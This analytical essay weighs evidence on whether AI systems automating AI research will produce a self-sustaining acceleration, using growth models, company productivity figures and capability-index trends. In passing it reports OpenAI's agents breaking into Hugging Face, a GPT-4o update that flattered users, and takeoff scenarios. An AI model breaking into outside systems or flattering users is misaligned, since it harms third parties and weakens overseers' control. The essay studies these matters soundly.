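In his 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that most algorithmic progress depends on work with data. He gives an example from Tülu 3, a language model he helped to train. A small set of computer-generated exercises in following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find because nobody could have reached it by optimising a single score.

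An automated search might find such effects if it tested every dataset on many skills, though it would need a lot of experimental compute. Work that no computer can test is harder to automate. Lambert doubts that AI supervisors could reliably judge the general feel of a model's conversation, and mentions an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter its users. In robotics, the equipment wears out and its surroundings change, so developers need a steady supply of new data to train models to control robots. Even a million AI researchers couldn't finish a six-month test of a robot's durability in a week.

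AI research may depend less on human data than many other kinds of work. A reader who replied to Lambert pointed out that a company can check whether a proposed idea improves a small model, then train AI systems on the results. It could also train them to predict how training runs will turn out. Both methods would let the company make up for a shortage of human data by using more chips to run experiments.

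Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities AI systems need to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so scarce data could leave AI systems poor at many practical jobs while their research on AI accelerated. The data shortage would slow that research only if good research judgement depended on experience that AI systems couldn't get from computer experiments.

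### Tasks that AI systems cannot do

Amdahl's law, the limit that sequential steps put on a project, applies in the same way to work that stays with people. If AI systems do a share f of the research instantly, people do the rest, and no task can replace another, research becomes

1/(1 − f)

times faster. Automating 50% of the work makes research 2 times faster, automating 90% makes it 10 times faster, and automating 99% makes it 100 times faster. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, as much as automating the first half of the work.

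The limit is less strict if researchers can do more of one task to make up for less of another. For example, a team short of people to judge its ideas might run more automated tests. In Tadepalli's model, the most research that a fixed human staff can support is 1/(1 − f) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ), where σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another. With his central value of 0.61 for σ, the exponent is about 2.6.

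| Share of tasks automated | Limit on research effort, σ = 0 | Limit on research effort, σ = 0.61 | Research effort with 1,000 AI researchers per person, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times | 210 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 134,000 times | 960 times |

The small σ in the middle of the range, 0.61, makes an enormous difference, but its source is weak. Tadepalli takes it from an economic model of AI automation, and nobody has measured it for research tasks. The figures also describe research effort rather than progress. With a λ of 0.3, multiplying research effort by 210 makes progress only about five times faster.

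If people keep doing a fixed share of the work, progress eventually stops accelerating. To sustain acceleration, automation must spread faster than improvements become harder to find. If no task can replace another, research effort cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), and it must rise by at least a factor of 2^(1/r) each time A doubles. With r = 1.4, that factor is 1.64, so each doubling of A must eliminate at least 39% of the remaining human work. If tasks can partly replace one another, with σ = 0.61, the required reduction is only about 18%.

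*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tadepalli, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) uses a model of task automation to examine how much the speed of automation matters. It treats AI as one sector of an economy in which discoveries in one field help researchers in another. In such a model, shortages need not be permanent, since a growing economy can pay for more chips and data. That helps over years but does little for a company trying to get past a bottleneck within months.

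### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli separates two ways better AI can speed up research. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks AI systems can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks they can do. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if both improve fast enough.

Neither efficiency nor capability gains are enough alone, because greater efficiency still leaves the remaining tasks to people and greater capability adds no AI workers. If a company can run the equivalent of 10,000 AI researchers, automating more tasks spreads those 10,000 over a wider range of work. Research capacity rises at first, but it can never exceed the total number of researchers, human and artificial.

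For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of the estimated yearly gain (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold) and gets 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. The threshold is 1, as with r.

The capability estimate starts from METR's finding that the time horizon of leading models (the length of the tasks they complete half the time) had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the human completion times of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Combining these figures with σ gives returns of 3.45, again above the threshold of 1.

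For software alone, these figures imply that the time horizon would double about every nine months. If people did half the work at the start, they would do 20% after nine months, 8% after 19 months and about 1% after three years. This estimate depends heavily on whether task length captures what makes research hard. METR's tasks have measurable completion times, unlike setting a laboratory's direction for the next year. If a small group of tasks stays unautomated for reasons other than length, the human share will eventually stop shrinking.

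In 200,000 simulations with different inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

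Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out experimental compute. If experiments are essential and hard to replace, there is a third condition: the supply of useful experiments must also grow fast enough. His 49% would then be too high. The model also treats AI systems with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient at the task, so it may understate what the best systems could do.

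### Friction between agents

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that AI systems will become central to building their successors, but that friction will prevent a fast takeoff. He expects losses and repetition to grow as companies use more agents. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. He expects the final limits to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take.

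He also thinks the research that agents can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. In his experience, over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. As a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, he saw great excitement about AutoML, a set of methods for designing models automatically, but it never changed his job.

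Lambert builds language models, and some of his observations fit the speedrun results, where agents made useful small changes and then ran out of ideas. But he doesn't measure how much each extra agent adds, and his clearest example is about human attention. If an AI system can choose tasks for other agents and judge their results, the number of tasks a person can invent in a day no longer matters. Lambert expects the AI systems to run into the same problem. He may be right, but they could divide the supervision among thousands of copies, and no one knows how well that would work. Trammell's proposed test with larger and larger groups of agents would show whether losses rise as quickly as Lambert expects.

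Friction would largely prevent a fast takeoff if it kept the speedup in progress below threefold despite a thousandfold rise in research effort. That would require λ to be below about 0.16, which is lower than most of the estimates, or people to keep doing at least a third of the work, with no way for other tasks to replace it.

Lambert's third source of friction is control over resources. Laboratories have few spare chips, and their leaders will keep deciding who gets them. He doubts that those leaders would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing power to run their own experiments. He added in his 2025 essay that if a little more computing power for research produced very fast progress, companies would shift computing power from serving customers to research.

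The reader who replied to that essay thought this would change once AI systems could do research well. The cost of running a model of a given quality is already falling quickly, and AI systems that made it fall much faster could save more computing power than they used. A profit-seeking company would then have a strong reason to give them chips, so its current spending is weak evidence of what it would do once it had them.

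Lambert forecasts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. This forecast is also mostly about the next few years, when people still supervise the agents, rather than about full automation.

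## Whether AI research is already speeding up

Since early 2025, AI systems have taken over most of the coding at the companies that build them, but the models those companies release have kept improving at roughly the pace they reached in 2024. To explain both facts, we need to know how much AI labour adds to research and whether its effect would be visible in the results.

### What the companies have measured

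Nearly all the evidence on AI labour comes from the companies' own records. Anthropic traces each line of code that enters its main codebase to a person or to Claude. By that count, Claude wrote over 80% of the code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers added about eight times as much code per day as they did in its first four years. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

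In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people judge this badly. Kwa (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey, included in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

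According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a blind spot that Claude models share could affect both the work and its rating.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long the company's agents run. Until June 2026, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. If a day of agent time were worth a day of human work, research effort would have roughly quadrupled, and with a λ of 0.5 the pace of progress would have doubled. But an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed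 at least one human intervention.

OpenAI also found that its researchers were running more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power grew over the same period, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to AI agents.

### How close the systems come to a strong researcher

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

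OpenAI studied what researchers use agents for by sorting the agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every phase between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total, but this is weak evidence about the agents' ability to plan, since choosing a research direction takes far fewer words than writing the code for it.

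Anthropic tested judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

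In these cases, the researcher's choice was easy to improve on. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with that record could be very useful for warning a researcher who is making a mistake, but it would often make things worse if it replaced a researcher who is choosing well.

Claude is much stronger at carrying out tasks that somebody else has chosen. On the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff give it, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged these sessions too, counting as successful those in which Claude completed the task without needing corrections. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human-written code, though they don't all agree. *My picture of the present in AI* describes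 AI-written code as generally sloppier, less reliable and less well understood, but adds that this does limited harm in much of AI research, where experiments tend to be small and self-contained.

The models' weaknesses extend beyond choosing goals. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, failed some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI mostly studies AI instead of building it, so the test provides little evidence about training models. But the tasks come from real work, and Epoch AI had no model of its own to promote.

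On this evidence, the best systems can match a strong researcher at running a well-specified experiment but not at the whole job. Any speed-up now would therefore come from people working with agents, and would be smaller than the one expected from full automation.

### From eight times the code to faster progress

In April 2026, Anthropic said that the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgement. This seems hard to reconcile with eight times as much code and a fourfold gain in self-reported output.

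METR researcher Thomas Kwa shows how all of these could be true, though he stresses that the analysis is his own opinion and that some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI speeds up only coding. In the simplest economic model, output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the time. Eight times as much code therefore gives 8^0.5, or 2.83, times the output.

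That exceeds the twofold limit that would apply if code and other work had to stay in fixed proportions. But under that limit, the amount of code could also have at most doubled, because researchers would have had no use for more. If the extra code is as useful as the old code, an eightfold increase implies that researchers can partly replace other work with code, for example by running a quick test instead of debating an idea.

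How easily code can replace other work makes surprisingly little difference to Kwa's estimate:

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they will have spent much more time coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same increase. The two effects nearly cancel out. Anthropic could show which row is closest by publishing how its researchers now spend their time.

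Code quality matters more. AI probably speeds up writing routine code more than writing code where mistakes have serious consequences, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI systems may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers with access to AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task, though this figure is very uncertain. Correcting for that would lower the estimate to about 2. Researchers also write code that is barely worth having, such as a diagram of every task in a project, because it now takes them almost no effort. Kwa's central guess is that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

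The pace of progress rises by less than researchers' speed, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace is proportional to researchers' speed to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. Under this formula, doubling the pace with the same computing power requires researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times. Anthropic has said that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it observes, or about 40 times if that gain is fourfold.

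The table converts each view into a present speed-up, assuming that the pace rises with a fixed power of researchers' productivity.

| Productivity gain needed to double the pace | Pace if researchers are 2.5 times as productive | Pace if they are 4 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 5-fold | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 40-fold | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

Redwood Research is very sceptical of Anthropic's figure, with good reason. The figure would mean that a staff working 40 times as fast, with far more time to design and analyse each experiment, made progress only twice as quickly. Anthropic hasn't published how it arrived at the number. Most of the table still supports the company's claim that AI has not doubled its pace, and the exception depends on the fourfold gain that Anthropic thinks is too high.

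### How much one point of capability must add

A company could double its pace of AI research once without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to produce another improvement at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how much added effort that takes.

Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In the feedback loop, research effort affects software quality, A, which affects capability, which in turn affects research effort.

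They estimate the link from effort to software by dividing growth rates, as in the historical estimates of r. A and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. They estimate the link from software to capability from the relationship between models' ECI scores and the computing power used to train them, assuming that doubling A has the same effect as doubling that computing power. A 1% rise in A then adds 0.065 ECI points, and a doubling adds about 4.5.

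They have almost no direct evidence on the remaining link, the percentage by which one more ECI point raises research effort. They therefore ask how large it would have to be. If we call it x and write it as a fraction, the loop sustains itself when

1 × 6.5 × x > 1,

so x must be above 0.154, or about 15% per point. At that value, one extra point raises research effort by 15%, which eventually raises A by 15%, which adds another point.

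One estimate of whether AI progress is close to sustaining its own acceleration compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent Claude Code, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. If it now makes them four times as productive, each point has multiplied their productivity by 4^(1/16), an increase of about 9%. At that rate, each point of progress leads to only about 0.56 of a further point. This feedback multiplies the software growth that comes from hiring people and buying chips by about 2.3 in the long run, but growth can't keep accelerating without them. To reach the threshold, where each point leads to one more, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold over those 16 points.

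Cunningham and colleagues consider even 9% an overestimate. The fourfold figure is self-reported and covers only people's output, but research also depends on computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain for researchers raises total research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point. Kwa's 2.5-fold estimate gives about 3%. The calculation also mixes two models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview but the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

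The threshold is also uncertain. It is lower if A has been growing faster than threefold a year, because the same research effort has then produced more progress.

| Yearly gain in software, if effort triples | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite one recent estimate of tenfold a year for the whole development process. On that estimate, the unadjusted 9% would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, while the adjusted 3–5% would still fall short. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. Total effort may well have grown faster than threefold lately, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

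In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model, and the calibration "very loose". A randomised trial that gave researchers models of different ability would measure part of this effect directly. The paper also suggests an indirect method, using older data which imply that raising a model's score by one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. If the company divides its budget efficiently, multiplying that percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers gives x.

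For x to reach 15%, that share would have to be about half the budget if the higher figure is right, and all of it if the lower one is. No company publishes the share. We can infer from OpenAI's 100-fold increase only that its coding agents used less than 1% of its research computing power six months earlier. They might now use 2% or 50%. This may be the easiest missing number for a company to supply, since the company could get it from its own accounts without running an experiment.

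The effect of each point is probably also increasing. As Cunningham and colleagues note, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore hide a recent crossing of the threshold. Suppose that productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points, then to four times its starting level over the last six. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the last six points would have added about 18%.

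Anthropic's code figures partly fit this pattern. Kwa reports that code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The latest increase was proportionally smaller than the one before, which is a reason not to extrapolate from the first-quarter jump.

### What the capability index can show

If AI labour is speeding up research, AI capabilities should eventually improve faster. They have already sped up once, but the cause seems to have been a new paradigm rather than a growing AI workforce. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow about 40% faster that October. Both changes came before the launch of Claude Code, when AI was still doing little of the research. Epoch AI links the acceleration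 to reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

Since 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that over the same period, the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. AI labour also grew, starting from almost nothing.

We can use their calibration to estimate how much the index would have risen without AI labour. If A triples each year, the index gains 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points. If the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, roughly its long-run rate, the index gains another 9. The total is 16 points a year, about what Epoch AI observes, so the index gives no sign that AI agents have sped up software progress.

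But it might not show a modest speed-up even if there were one. Doubling the pace of software progress would add only 7 points a year, and a 1.5-fold speed-up about 3.5. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is about 7 points wide. A sustained doubling should become visible within a year or two, unless growth in training compute slowed at the same time. Most of the speed-ups that follow from Kwa's estimate would be hard to distinguish from noise.

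The same problem affects claims that an acceleration began in early 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview followed about two months later with a large jump in its ability to break into computer systems. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers it too early to tell. Mythos Preview is one data point, and its jump may come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't repeat every few months. Anthropic's ECI estimates also may not match Epoch AI's. The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to put Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's scale and got a smaller jump, although at least one score in his comparison appears to be wrong.

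### Why so much AI labour leaves so little trace

People who expect self-improvement to fizzle can argue that research got harder and this offset the extra effort. The growth equation supports part of this. With a return to research of 1, effort has to triple every year to keep A tripling. Kwa's 2.5-fold gain for researchers, converted with Greenblatt's formula, multiplies total effort by about 1.7, which equals less than six months of that ordinary growth in effort. All the AI labour added so far could therefore be useful without visibly changing the trend.

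The calculation shows only that AI's contribution is still small compared with the growth in people and chips. The result would be quite different if AI labour multiplied total effort by ten in a single year, so the calculation doesn't mean that a much larger AI workforce would be absorbed too.

AI labour may also add less than Kwa estimates, because faster coding moves the bottleneck elsewhere. Anthropic says that reviewing code has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it, and that its staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Some of Claude's work might also never have been done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The maintenance was valuable, but counting it as four years of research would exaggerate the gain, because nobody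 would have spent that long on it.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI systems that improve only some parts of AI development could cause a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient makes training 1.8 times more efficient. Making it a hundred times more efficient raises that only to 1.98. Progress looks rapid at first, then almost stops until AI systems learn to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

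Finally, the public index may miss progress inside the companies because it covers only models that Epoch AI can test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and later tightened the restrictions on its new Astra model. In the week after the new restrictions, the chips assigned to Astra-class training fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Safety restrictions can therefore delay a flagship model while much of the research continues, in which case the public trend would understate the pace inside the company. Epoch AI's workplace test suggests that the index can also overstate progress, since the models that top it still fell short on real tasks.

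I find it most convincing that AI's contribution is small, because this explanation doesn't require a sudden rise in difficulty or large hidden gains. It also fits Anthropic's statement that its pace has not doubled. But it relies on Kwa's estimate for one company, which may be ahead of the others in using AI.

The companies' case for an acceleration depends less on the ECI than on the trend in their internal figures. Anthropic argues that brilliant insights are rare in AI research, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this work. So even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people could spend nearly all their time choosing directions while Claude did the rest, and each person would direct far more research than before.

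That is a good argument for expecting a larger speed-up than today's, but a weaker one for expecting a speed-up that sustains itself. People would still have to choose the research directions, and agents first exhaust the routine improvements they find most easily, as they did in the NanoGPT speedrun. Anthropic similarly thinks the most likely outcome is that AI development becomes substantially automated and more efficient while people continue to set the direction.

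### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI systems first help with programming, then work more independently, and eventually make scientific discoveries. Their predictions about what would happen after that differed, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

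That difference is hard to interpret. Researchers at the companies can see unreleased models and internal results, but they also chose to work at places trying to automate research. The sample isn't representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, mostly for their relevant publications or talks, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before AI agents wrote most of the companies' code.

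Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research, and half of them expected companies to keep such models internal. A common reason was that chips serving customers can't also do research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If companies do keep these models internal, the public will have a harder time seeing an acceleration just as it becomes more likely.

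Forecasts about recursive self-improvement often concern different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028 at 60%. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. These forecasts and targets describe how much of the work AI systems will do, not how much faster progress will be.

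In a METR study from August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power, from chips and software together, would triple by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, this tripling would require software to improve about five times as fast as before. One could accept Clark's forecast and still doubt that such a speedup will happen, because a system might be able to build its successor but not five times as fast.

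Kwa expects a smaller change sooner. In July 2026, he guessed that AI could double the overall pace of research and development within about a year, once researchers are about 3.5 times as productive as they would be without it.
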